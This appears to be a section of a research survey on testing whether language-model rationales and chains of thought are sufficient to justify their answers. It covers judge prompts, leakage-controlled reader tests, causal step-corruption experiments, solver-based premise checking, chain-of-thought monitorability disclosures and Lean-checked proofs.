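| *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* | Question, rationale | The image, the correct answer | 0 to 10, a predicted answer and an explanation |
| Ao and colleagues | Conversation, question, reasoning, correct answer | – | Yes or no, with an explanation |
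| Joren and colleagues | Question, documents | Any answer | Sufficient or insufficient |

Hiding the image from the judge prevents it from using the image to fill gaps in the rationale. Suppose someone asks what color the car beside the stop sign is, and the rationale locates the car but never mentions its color. A judge that could see the image might read the color from it and overlook the omission. The same precaution would work elsewhere, such as withholding a patient's file from a judge assessing a written diagnosis.

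The scale in the vision-language prompt is less carefully defined than the coverage scale. A score of 0 means the question is impossible to answer from the rationale, and 10 means it is fully answerable with clear support, but nothing distinguishes a 6 from a 7. The requested output also puts the score before the explanation.

The human check in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* did not test the judge's sufficiency scores. Five people each read 50 rationales, again without the image, and predicted the answers. Their predictions agreed with the judge's in 83.3% of cases. The paper cites this agreement to support using the judge to measure sufficiency, but a judge could predict answers well and still give every rationale a 9. The judge also agreed with the vision-language model's own answers more often than the people did (94.3% against 86.2%). It may have followed the reasoning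 better, or it may have more readily adopted an answer that the rationale stated or hinted at. The next section discusses that problem.

**Filtering training data.** Ao and colleagues had spoken dialogues with good replies but no written reasoning. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, write the reasoning from the conversation alone, without seeing the existing reply, so it could lead to a different one. DeepSeek-R1 then judged whether the reasoning was consistent overall and sufficient to justify the existing reply, which the prompt presents as the correct answer. It must answer no if uncorrected mistakes, unjustified steps or missing information prevent the reasoning from reaching that reply.

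Asking a model directly fits the earlier definition of sufficiency better than measuring coverage does, because the reasoning must still justify the answer by the end. The triangle derivation whose author withdraws it in favor of "Newton's law of triangles" gets full marks for coverage but should fail here. A "no" is harder to interpret, however, because it can mean either an error or a gap in the rationale. This matters little for a filter, which discards the example in both cases.

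Ao and colleagues run the judge five times and take the majority verdict, which makes the result more stable but not always more accurate. If the runs are independent and the judge flags a certain gap in 60% of them, a majority of five flags it 68% of the time. If the judge flags the gap in only 40% of runs, the majority flags it 32% of the time. Voting therefore makes the judge more likely to catch gaps it usually flags and less likely to catch those it usually misses. Gaps are also harder to catch when the same model is both writer and judge, because DeepSeek-R1 can probably fill in, when judging, a step it skipped when writing.

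### Judging without an answer

Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. The judge doesn't have to be given the answer, so it can be used before anyone has produced one.

Their examples show how strict this standard is. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. The judge may combine several facts but may not invent a connection between them. For example, it can't conclude that Bob was born in New York from the fact that his mother was.

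Joren and colleagues tested the method on 115 questions and contexts that they had labeled by hand. They deliberately made the set difficult. Insufficient contexts often mentioned the person or place in the question, so a judge couldn't succeed by looking for those names. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, agreed with the labels on 93.0% of the items when its prompt included one worked example. Joren and colleagues compared it with FLAMe, a smaller model trained as a general judge, and with two methods that, unlike these models, are given the correct answer. TRUE-NLI, an older model trained to recognize entailment, checks whether the context entails the answer. The other method searches the context for the answer's words. The published precision and recall imply the detection and false alarm rates below.

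| Method | Sees the answer | Accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 92% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 87% | 13% |
| FLAMe | No | 87.8% | 81% | 6% |
| TRUE-NLI | Yes | 82.6% | 94% | 27% |
| Word search | Yes | 80.9% | 87% | 24% |

A single example in the prompt cut Gemini's false alarms from eight contexts to four. The entailment model found slightly more of the insufficient contexts than Gemini did, but it also rejected over a quarter of the sufficient ones. Some of those rejections come from a difference in criteria rather than poor judgment. If two people share a name, the documents may describe one while the official answer concerns the other. The context then supports a plausible answer without entailing the official one, so it is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition but fails the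 entailment test.

The 93% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.86, which is high, but with only 115 items the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. The result also concerns documents, which mostly state facts, while a rationale argues for its answer. A confident argument may sway a judge more than a page that merely mentions the right person.

To apply to rationales, the definition must also require that the reasoning support the stated answer. Suppose the warranty reply gave all the dates, showing that the repair took place after the warranty had run out, but then answered that the repair *is* covered. The judge would call the reasoning sufficient because it supports a plausible answer, even though the reply states the opposite answer.

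### What developers report

Developers of the most advanced models have started to publish legibility scores, but coverage has had less attention. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, November 2026) proposes five indicators that these developers should report, chosen from 21 candidates: outside access to chains of thought and details of the model's architecture, legibility, faithfulness, how often monitors catch harmful behavior, and how much reading the chain of thought helps them.

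Coverage narrowly missed Davies and Bearman's list. They rated each candidate from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and coverage tied with legibility at 18 points out of 25. Coverage scored higher on how easily developers could report it and how willing they would be to do so, while legibility scored higher on how informative it is. They broke the tie in favor of legibility because it measures readability directly, whereas they treat coverage as an indirect proxy. In their ratings, which mostly date from a July 2026 version, they describe the coverage framework as existing but "unadopted".

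Their choice is defensible for monitoring, but it leaves out coverage, which is the more useful score for judging sufficiency. The rationale "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets a perfect 4 for legibility, because anyone can read it, but only 2 for coverage. A developer could therefore publish excellent legibility scores for a model whose reasoning leaves out many steps.

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish an average legibility score from 0 to 4 across different types of task the model solves. They say the judge should be calibrated against human ratings, and the coverage score needs the same check. In their audit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a "partial" mark for legibility, though they note that the companies define and measure it differently. They say Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) comes closest to their proposed measure, and quote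 it as describing the model's chain of thought as legible, although harder to monitor than in past models.

Newer models may also weaken the case for testing only on hard tasks. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's September 2026 statement that GPT-6 Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without any chain of thought. Models that needed to write out their reasoning for a task in October 2025 may have successors that don't. Developers who track coverage would then have to keep finding harder tasks, so scores from different years would come from different tests.

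## Testing a rationale by deriving the answer from it

A direct verdict is only the judge's opinion about whether a reader could reach the answer. Researchers can also have a reader try. For the warranty reply, a developer would:

1. delete the conclusion, "so the repair is not covered", and any rewording of it
2. give the question and the remaining text to a second language model, the reader
3. ask the reader for an answer, with "can't tell" as an option
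4. compare its answer with the chatbot's.

A careful reader would choose "can't tell" because the repair date is missing, so the reply fails the test. Without that option, the reader would have to guess yes or no and would often match the chatbot by luck. The test has to compare the reader's answer with the chatbot's *stated* answer, even if that answer is wrong, because a sufficient rationale may have a false premise.

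The method doesn't require a scale of completeness. It detects a gap when the gap prevents the reader from deriving the answer, even if the reader doesn't notice it. But a reader can reach the answer when the rationale is insufficient, either by solving the problem itself or by copying an answer that the rationale reveals.

### From 48 points to 21

Suppose a reader model attempts 100 questions under three conditions:

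| What the reader sees | Stated answers reached |
|---|---|
| Question only | 40 |
| Question and full rationale | 88 |
| Question and rationale, without sentences that give away the answer | 61 |

The reader can reach 40 of the answers alone, so the 88 can't be taken as a count of sufficient rationales. Running the test without the rationales and subtracting the result controls for this, and leaves an apparent gain of 48 points.

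Part of that gain comes from answer leakage, where sentences such as "this leaves only option C" let the reader copy an answer without following any reasoning. Removing such sentences and rerunning the test controls for this. The gain then falls from 48 points to 21 (61 − 40), so leakage accounted for more than half of it.

If the reader still gets the same 40 questions right as it did without rationales, the rationales helped with 21 of the other 60, or 35%. The test can't show whether the rationales for the original 40 are sufficient, because the reader could answer those questions without them. The 39 failures aren't all due to insufficient rationales, either. The reader may have misunderstood some of the rationales, and removing a giveaway can also remove a necessary step. For example, removing "the square root of 25 is 5" to hide the answer also removes the last step of the derivation.

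Deleting the final line of a rationale rarely stops it from giving away the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares chains of thought that a model wrote with and without seeing the correct answer. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the text in 48.7% of the chains written with the answer visible and 36.5% of those written without it. Explanations written after the answer are therefore especially likely to need a control for leaked answers.

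### How the controls developed

Early tests used a simpler kind of rationale, snippets that a model selects from its own input, such as the phrases that make a film review positive. Researchers often compared these snippets with ones that people had marked, but a match doesn't show that the model relied on them. To measure that, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined a sufficiency score:

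sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here m(x)ⱼ is the probability the model assigns to its predicted answer j after reading the whole text x, and m(r)ⱼ is the probability it assigns to j after reading only the snippets r. If a model is 95% confident that a review is positive after reading all of it, and 90% confident after reading only the snippets, the score is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and lower scores are better.

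A score can also be low because the model's predictions depend little on the text. On a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, randomly chosen words scored 0.005 on average, better than the words chosen by two standard methods for finding important ones (0.022 and 0.031). The model did poorly on these questions, so it probably made little use of the passages.

The ERASER formula doesn't suit explanations in a model's own words, because they aren't part of the input. Researchers usually scored those explanations by how closely their wording resembled human ones. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that this shows only whether an explanation sounds like a person wrote it. They measured **simulatability**, how well a reader can predict a model's output from its input and explanation, and controlled for both confounds.

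Their reader was T5-Base, a small language model from 2019. Each example scores 1 if the reader predicts the output only with the explanation, −1 if it does so only without it, and 0 otherwise. They then split the examples into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking if the reader can predict the output from it without seeing the question. The final score, LAS, gives the two groups equal weight:

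LAS = ½ (average for non-leaking explanations + average for leaking explanations)

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On commonsense questions, the reader predicted 92.3% of one model's answers from its explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers from human explanations. But the model's explanations scored −1.3 points on LAS, compared with 14.7 for the human ones.

Three of the researchers checked T5 by trying to guess the answer from the explanation alone on 600 examples. They succeeded in 428 cases, and T5 had missed 87 of these leaks, or 20%. Crowd workers' ratings were no more reliable as a check, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked its answer.

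LAS has two weaknesses as a test of sufficiency. First, a rationale can count as leaking just because it is complete. If it gives the lengths of a right triangle's legs and works out the hypotenuse, a reader can get the answer without seeing the question. Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in itself, but their grouping can't distinguish a full derivation from a bare answer. Second, LAS weights the leaking and nonleaking groups equally, even when one is tiny. In one dataset, T5 classed about 97% of human explanations as leaking, so the other 3% determined half the score. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined.

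*REV* (2022) replaced the grouping with a comparison against an empty rationale, which only combines the question and answer into a statement. But Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *RORA* that if this statement already reveals the answer, there is almost nothing left to measure.

An obvious alternative is to blank out the words that leak, but blanks leave clues. In "The warranty does ___ cover this repair", the word "does" suggests that the missing word is "not". Jiang and colleagues use three steps instead:

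1. They train a small model to predict the answer from the rationale alone and mark the words it relies on most. A small model can't follow much reasoning, so these words are likely to be giveaways.
2. A second model rewrites the marked words to fit each possible answer. One version might end "the answer is True" and another "the answer is False".
3. They train the reader on all the versions while keeping the correct answer the same, so it learns to ignore the marked words.

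The RORA score is how much the rationale raises, on average, the log-probability that a reader model assigns to the correct answer. The table shows results for a set of true-or-false questions, with a T5 model as the reader.

| Rationale | Score without the leakage control | RORA score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, such as "People can ride horses" | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.673 | 0.119 |
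| The question and answer combined into a statement | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.673 | 0.038 |

If a reader would otherwise guess between two answers, a rationale can produce a gain of at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Stating the answer produces nearly all of that gain when the control is not used. With the control, adding the answer to the facts makes almost no difference, and the two empty rationales score much lower.

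RORA measures how much a set of rationales helps on average, not whether any one of them is complete. The score also depends heavily on which language model reads the rationales. With T5, the facts scored 0.115, roughly equivalent to raising the probability of the correct answer from 50% to 56%. When Jiang and colleagues replaced T5 with DeBERTa, another language model, the same facts scored 0.381, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 73%. The scores of individual rationales had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, which is modest but far better than the 0.05 for REV.

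### How far the reader may reason

Newer readers can reason at length, so researchers also have to decide how much reasoning to allow. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave chains of thought from three open models to four weaker ones. They cut each chain into ten parts and showed the readers progressively more of it. In one condition the reader had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first.

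With the whole chain, the readers did almost as well as the models that had written it. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the average gap was only 0.17 percentage points, although the weakest reader, Qwen3-0.6B, could solve just 15.6% of the problems by itself. This small gap is weak evidence that the chains were excellent rationales, because readers who had to answer immediately were mostly copying the answer from the chain. In that condition, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the chain stated the answer.

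When the readers could continue reasoning, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the chain stated the answer, so they couldn't have copied those answers from it. But this doesn't show that the partial chains were sufficient, because the readers worked out the remaining steps themselves, as a judge does when it fills gaps in a rationale.

Neither condition matches the definition of sufficiency, which allows the reader small steps but not large ones. Limiting the length of the reader's own reasoning might come closer, and so might choosing a reader that knows about as much as the intended audience. Both are approximations, since a model can take a large step in a few words.

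Which confound matters more depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge-heavy multiple-choice questions, 64.4% of the first correct immediate answers came before the chain stated the answer. The readers' scores also differed before they saw any of the chain, which suggests they relied on their own knowledge. A test on competition mathematics therefore needs, above all, a good control for leakage, while a test on factual questions needs a good measurement of what the reader can answer without the chain.

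### Recovering a judge's verdict

The same method can test the reasons judges give for their verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both from 2025), compare pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages on criteria such as relevance and truthfulness. In the relevant conditions, each judge wrote a rationale and then chose response A, response B or a tie.

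Human annotators then read 390 of these rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the responses, and identified the preference each one expressed. A model trained to recognize entailment did the same. The table covers the rationales for wrong verdicts, meaning verdicts that disagreed with the benchmark's human label.

| Reader | Recovers the judge's wrong verdict | Recovers the correct verdict |
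|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 87% | 2% |
| Automated reader | 70% | 14% |

The annotators marked most of the remaining 11% as "can't tell". As a control, they read 75 rationales written by people and recovered the writer's preference from 99% of them, so the task was not hard. The automated reader agreed with the annotators on only 72% of the judges' rationales, and it understated how often a rationale pointed to the judge's own verdict.

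A successful derivation is therefore no evidence that an answer is correct. These results also don't clearly show that the rationales were sufficient, because the annotators only had to identify a preference, and a sentence such as "Response A is better" reveals one without giving a reason. Mikhailov and colleagues ran a control for this leakage, but only with the automated reader. Across all the wrong verdicts, that reader recovered the judge's choice about 66% of the time, and masking explicit statements of preference reduced this to 59%. Guessing among three verdicts would give about 33%, so most of the above-chance accuracy remained. Some of it may come from unsupported praise. For example, "A is accurate and B is vague" indicates a verdict even after masking, but doesn't show what B left vague.

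### A stricter meaning of "sufficient"

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, study rationales for labeling social media claims real or fake. A typical rationale has more than ten steps, such as checking the source or the scientific plausibility. To find out how much each step matters, they remove it and measure the change in the log-probability of the label:

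Δₗ = log P(label | claim, full rationale) − log P(label | claim, rationale without step l)

Wang and colleagues then rank the steps and find the smallest number of top-ranked steps that restores the original confidence. Among rationales with correct labels, two steps were enough in about 2.8% of cases, and four or fewer in about 12.9%. They conclude that very few rationales are sufficient.

These figures show how concentrated the support is, not whether it is complete by the definition used here. On this measure, a flawless proof that needs ten steps would count as evidence against sufficiency. Removing single steps also gives misleading results when a rationale contains repetition. If the warranty reply gave the repair date twice, removing either mention would change nothing, so both would look useless.

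The threshold also seems to contain a mistake. The selected steps must give the label a log-probability of at least 0.99 times that given by the full rationale, presumably to allow a small loss of confidence. But log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying by 0.99 raises the requirement. If the full rationale gives the label a probability of 90%, the selected steps must give it about 90.1%, which even the full rationale doesn't reach. If the code follows the printed formula, the published shares are probably too low.

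### Whether the rationale produced the answer

A successful reader test doesn't show that the author used the rationale to reach its answer. Researchers test that by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the author's answer changes.

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* defines the **probability of sufficiency** of a chain S for a question q with correct answer y:

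PS(S, q) = P(A_do(S) = y | A ≠ y, S̄, q)

S̄ is the model's original reasoning, A is its wrong answer, and do(S) means replacing the original reasoning with S. The formula gives the probability that this replacement would have corrected the answer.

The definition counts only questions that the model got wrong without a rationale, so it excludes those the model could answer anyway. The invented reader got 60 questions wrong alone. If it still gets the other 40 right when given rationales, the probability of sufficiency is 48/60, or 80%, with the full rationales and 21/60, or 35%, without the giveaways.

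In its experiments, however, the paper sets PS to 1 if the chain yields the correct answer and 0 otherwise. This simpler rule drops the requirement that the model was wrong before, which served as the control. A model that has memorized the sides of a 3-4-5 triangle could get a 1 for any chain.

The method then removes steps that the model doesn't need. With Qwen-2.5-72B, a model from 2024, one version cut the average chain for grade-school mathematics problems from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. A child learning to solve these problems might well need some of the removed steps.

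In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) test whether a model follows its own written reasoning. They take a chain of thought that led to a correct answer, corrupt one step (for example, by changing a 2 to a 7), delete everything after it, and make the model continue. The model may ignore the error, correct it explicitly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model ended with a wrong answer.

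| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed their written reasoning more often on tasks they found harder. Jia and Mu also made the same kind of numerical change in a set of hard arithmetic problems, and Gemma's rate rose to 64.5%. Different kinds of error therefore don't fully explain the difference. The DeepSeek model, which learned from the output of a larger reasoning model, followed fewer errors overall.

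The 40.9% is probably too high. In a random sample of Gemma's continuations on BIG-Bench Hard, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, while the automatic labels gave 44%. The annotators' rates for the other two datasets were 15% and 0%. All three models are small and date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

A model that recovers from a bad step may still have relied on the good ones, just as someone who spots a typo in their notes may still be relying on the notes. Jia and Mu call a chain "load-bearing" when it constrains the answer. They distinguish this from faithfulness, since a chain can constrain the answer without accurately describing the model's computation.

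A rationale can be sufficient for a reader even if the model doesn't use it. On GSM8K, Gemma writes out its arithmetic, and a reader can often check every step. Yet Gemma still reached the right answer in 96% of cases after a step was corrupted. It may have another way to reach the answer, such as a shortcut in its internal computation, that doesn't depend on the text.

A rationale can affect a model's answer without giving a reader enough information to derive it. Suppose a model writes "Creatinine clearance is 25 mL/min" and then recommends half the usual dose. If changing the 25 to 45 makes it recommend the full dose, the note affects its answer. But a patient can't work out the dose from the note, because the dosing rule is in the model's memory and not in the text.

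Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave partial chains of thought of different lengths from twelve open models to two much weaker readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and averaged the readers' accuracy over those lengths. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models at solving the problems, but it ranked eleventh by how accurate the readers were when given its chains. The rankings stayed similar when they used only text from before the correct answer first appeared, so leaked answers don't seem to explain them.

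However, strong models can write chains that weak readers find easy to use. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models, and its chains ranked first. The measure also gives higher scores to chains that help early, so a complete chain with its decisive step near the end would score poorly, even if a reader who saw all of it could follow every step.

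## Checking each step and finding the missing premises

When a reader fails to derive the answer, the failure doesn't show where the gap is. Checking each step can. The checker splits the rationale into single claims, links each claim to the ones it relies on, and tests each link separately. With the repair date added, the warranty reply becomes:

| Step | Claim | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The warranty lasts two years | Given |
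| 2 | The purchase was in March 2023 | Given |
| 3 | The warranty ran out in March 2025 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The repair was in June 2025 | Given |
| 5 | The warranty does not cover the repair | 3 and 4 |

Without step 4, the first three steps are still sound, but step 5 no longer follows. A rationale is insufficient if any step the answer depends on doesn't follow. An unsupported remark elsewhere, such as that this phone often breaks, doesn't make the rationale insufficient, because the answer doesn't depend on it. A test of sufficiency should therefore start at the answer and work backward, checking only the steps it reaches.

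*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) builds such a graph automatically. A language model finds the premises of each step, the earlier steps that are necessary and sufficient for it, and then judges the step given only those premises. The model then has less material to fill gaps with, although it can still use its own knowledge. The method then follows the links to find steps that are correct in themselves but depend on a faulty one.

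A checker is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer rationale. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 45% of sufficient 30-step rationales.

### Translating the steps into logic

*VeriCoT*, from November 2025, leaves the test of each link to a solver, a program that works out by logic alone whether some statements entail another. The system handles each step as follows:

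1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, a formal language with terms such as "and", "if" and "for all". If the existing vocabulary can't express the step, the model defines new terms and tries again, up to three times.
2. The solver, Z3, checks whether the step contradicts the statements accepted so far. If it does, the system records an error.
3. Otherwise, Z3 checks whether the accepted statements entail the step. If so, the system accepts it.
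4. If not, the model proposes premises from the question, the source documents or common sense. The system drops any that contradict the accepted statements.
5. Z3 tests the step again with the remaining premises. If it still doesn't follow, the system marks it "ungrounded".

Suppose the conversation contains the warranty terms and the purchase date. The first two steps of the original reply then pass, because the model can take both premises from the conversation. The last step, that the repair is not covered, neither follows from the others nor contradicts them. The model might propose the premise that a warranty covers only repairs made before it expires. This is reasonable common sense, but it isn't enough, because all the statements could be true of a repair in June 2024, which the warranty covers. The system therefore correctly marks the step as ungrounded.

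But the model might also propose that the repair took place after March 2025. Nothing accepted so far contradicts this, so the system keeps it, and the step now follows. The reply passes because the system added the missing premise when it should have reported that it was missing. Dropping inconsistent premises can't prevent this, because nothing in the conversation settles whether the repair took place after March 2025.

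*VeriCoT* can optionally have a judge review the premises. If a premise is attributed to a document, the judge checks that the document supports it. A premise labeled common sense only has to be acceptable to the judge in context, so an invented repair date would face an easier test under that label. The judge accepted 84% of the common-sense premises in a set of tax-law questions and 93% in a biomedical set. These rates are the judge's own verdicts, so they don't measure how many invented premises it let through.

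Even so, the method improves on a direct verdict. A judge that assumes the repair was recent may never mention that assumption, but this method lists it, so a person can reject it.

The system is also stricter than the definition of sufficiency in one respect, because it tests whether the premises have a source as well as whether they lead to the answer. If the reply gave a repair date that appeared nowhere in the conversation, the reader would have everything needed to reach the answer, but the system could still mark the date as ungrounded.

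### Earlier work on missing premises

Researchers had language models generate missing premises well before *VeriCoT*. In *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information*, Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2022) hid one premise from short proofs and had a system recover it by working forward from the remaining premises and backward from the conclusion. They point out that assuming the conclusion itself trivially solves the task, and that no simple principle rules this out.

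They filtered the proposals with a round-trip test, in which a second model had to reproduce the conclusion from the proposed premise and the known one. In a sample of steps from the search, the share that human annotators judged valid rose from 40% to 73%. But the filter also removed many good proposals. On elementary science questions, the share of hidden premises the system recovered fell from 39% to 14%.

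The filter also let some incomplete arguments through. The system was given the premise "A reptile does not have fur" and the conclusion that animals in the taxonomic groups bird and reptile don't have fur, and it proposed the missing premise "Birds do not have fur". The filter accepted the argument, although no premise mentioned taxonomic groups. The models date from 2022 and were small, but it's still a problem that a premise can repair an argument without the writer being entitled to assume it.

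### How much reasoning passes

The table shows how often chains of thought passed *VeriCoT*, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Questions | All chains | Without proposed premises | Chains with a right answer | Chains with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 3.3% | 56% | 11% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 2.9% | 26% | 22% |
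| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% | 17% | 10% |

Almost no chain of reasoning passes the step-by-step check unless the model may add missing premises, even in logic puzzles that state all the rules. A pass is good evidence of a right answer on the puzzles but hardly any evidence in biomedicine, where chains with wrong answers pass nearly as often as those with right ones. These figures don't measure how often the model detects gaps, since a right answer can have an insufficient rationale.

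Some failures have nothing to do with gaps. In one puzzle, the rationale correctly derives that a mouse visits a rabbit, but remarks along the way that no animal eats another except that the mouse eats the tiger. The system marks this remark as ungrounded and fails the whole chain, although the answer doesn't depend on it. (The remark is also false. The puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog, but the system had not yet taken that sentence as a premise, so the solver couldn't see the contradiction.)

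In a tax-law example, the system couldn't translate the phrase "there might be jurisdictional implications" because its logic can't express possibility. The model then deleted the sentence, and the chain passed. The deletion was harmless here, but a system that rewards deleting whatever it can't translate could also lead the model to delete a necessary qualification.

Reasoning that only makes a conclusion probable is even harder to check. A rash and a tick bite support a diagnosis of Lyme disease without entailing it, so a solver will report a gap. The model can make the argument valid by adding the premise "anyone with this rash and a tick bite has Lyme disease", but that premise is false.

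Proposing premises can also expose a mistake. A rationale about drug delivery included the claim that certain channels in cell membranes pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), followed by the conclusion that they let large therapeutic molecules through. The model added the fact that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found a contradiction that a reader could easily have missed.

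### A judge with and without a theorem prover

*LogicGraph*, from February 2026, compares this kind of check with direct judging. It contains 900 logic problems, each with 2 to 19 valid derivations. A program builds each problem backward from its conclusion, and a language model turns the formulas into a story, for example about a research team and its funding. The tested models then write as many proofs as they can.

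To check a proof, a language model splits it into steps, finds the premises each step cites, and translates everything into formulas. Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, then tests whether each step follows from its cited premises and whether the conclusion follows from the premises the proof uses. The table shows how often this method and three ordinary judges agreed with human annotators on whether steps and whole proofs were valid. The ordinary judges also received reference proofs for comparison.

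| Checker | Reference proofs | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Yes | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking version | Yes | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Prover9 | No | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with Prover9 | No | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The first and last rows use the same language model. It disagreed with the annotators on about 5% of proofs with the prover and on nearly 29% without it, despite having the reference proofs. A stronger judge narrowed the difference but didn't close it. These models all date from 2025, so a current judge may do better unaided.

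The ordinary judges made mistakes in both directions. In the example described earlier, they passed a step by QwQ-32B that Prover9 rejected because it didn't cite this rule:

Operational ∧ Dispensers → Controlled

Another model's solution to the same problem cited the rule, and every checker accepted it. The judges therefore gave the same verdict whether the rule was there or not. (How often judges fill gaps in general is a matter for the next section.)

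In the opposite mistake, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected a valid step. The step concluded that there is no infection from three premises: the sample involves a research team or a medicinal plant; if it involves a research team, there is no infection; and if it involves a medicinal plant, there is no infection. The model accepted the same step when it only had to translate it for Prover9. As a judge, it seems to have considered the step invalid because it was compressed.

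A prover has the opposite weakness, because it accepts a valid step of any size. A "proof" that cited every rule in the story and then stated the conclusion would pass both of *LogicGraph*'s tests if Prover9 could find the derivation. Formal checking can therefore show that no premise is missing, but not that the steps are small enough for a particular reader.

The 95% also comes from favorable conditions. Four of the paper's authors did the annotation. Because the problems began as formulas, the translator had examples of how formulas and sentences matched. The figures measure raw agreement, so they don't separate missed gaps from false alarms.

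Ordinary chains of thought are much messier. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) combined fact-checking by web search with a logic check in Z3, using GPT-5 for the language work, and tested the system on 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 chains of thought. Z3 flags any small leap or unstated assumption. The system found 80% of the erroneous sentences, compared with 66% for GPT-5 alone, but only 31% of its flags were correct, compared with 43% of GPT-5's. Chen and colleagues accept the lower precision because a person reviews the flags. The results cover errors of every kind, including some that don't affect sufficiency because the chain later corrects them.

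### Proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians can go further and write the whole rationale in a formal language. The most popular is Lean, whose checker verifies that a proof derives its theorem from the axioms and earlier results by permitted rules. If a premise or an inference is missing, the proof doesn't compile. Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, but this is still the strictest test available of whether a rationale is sufficient for the formal statement.

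AI has made the test far more practical. In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can check their own papers.

The test doesn't show whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it can compile, although the statement itself does.

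A mistake that makes a theorem false is therefore likely to be noticed, but one that makes it easier to prove is more dangerous because the file can still compile. For example, a file that stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for n = 4 would compile with a centuries-old proof of that case.

Something similar happened with the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it does. In the warranty case, the equivalent would be a correct proof that a repair after March 2025 isn't covered, which doesn't answer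 the customer's question.

Comparing the statements can be a large task. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The proof depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

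A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying *written* proof is sufficient. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had AI agents compare parts of Anthropic's code with the papers behind it. The code states the final theorem correctly and uses only Lean's standard axioms. But some intermediate results cover only the special case that the proof needs, and others use different definitions from the papers. Asher found no established error in either the code or the papers.

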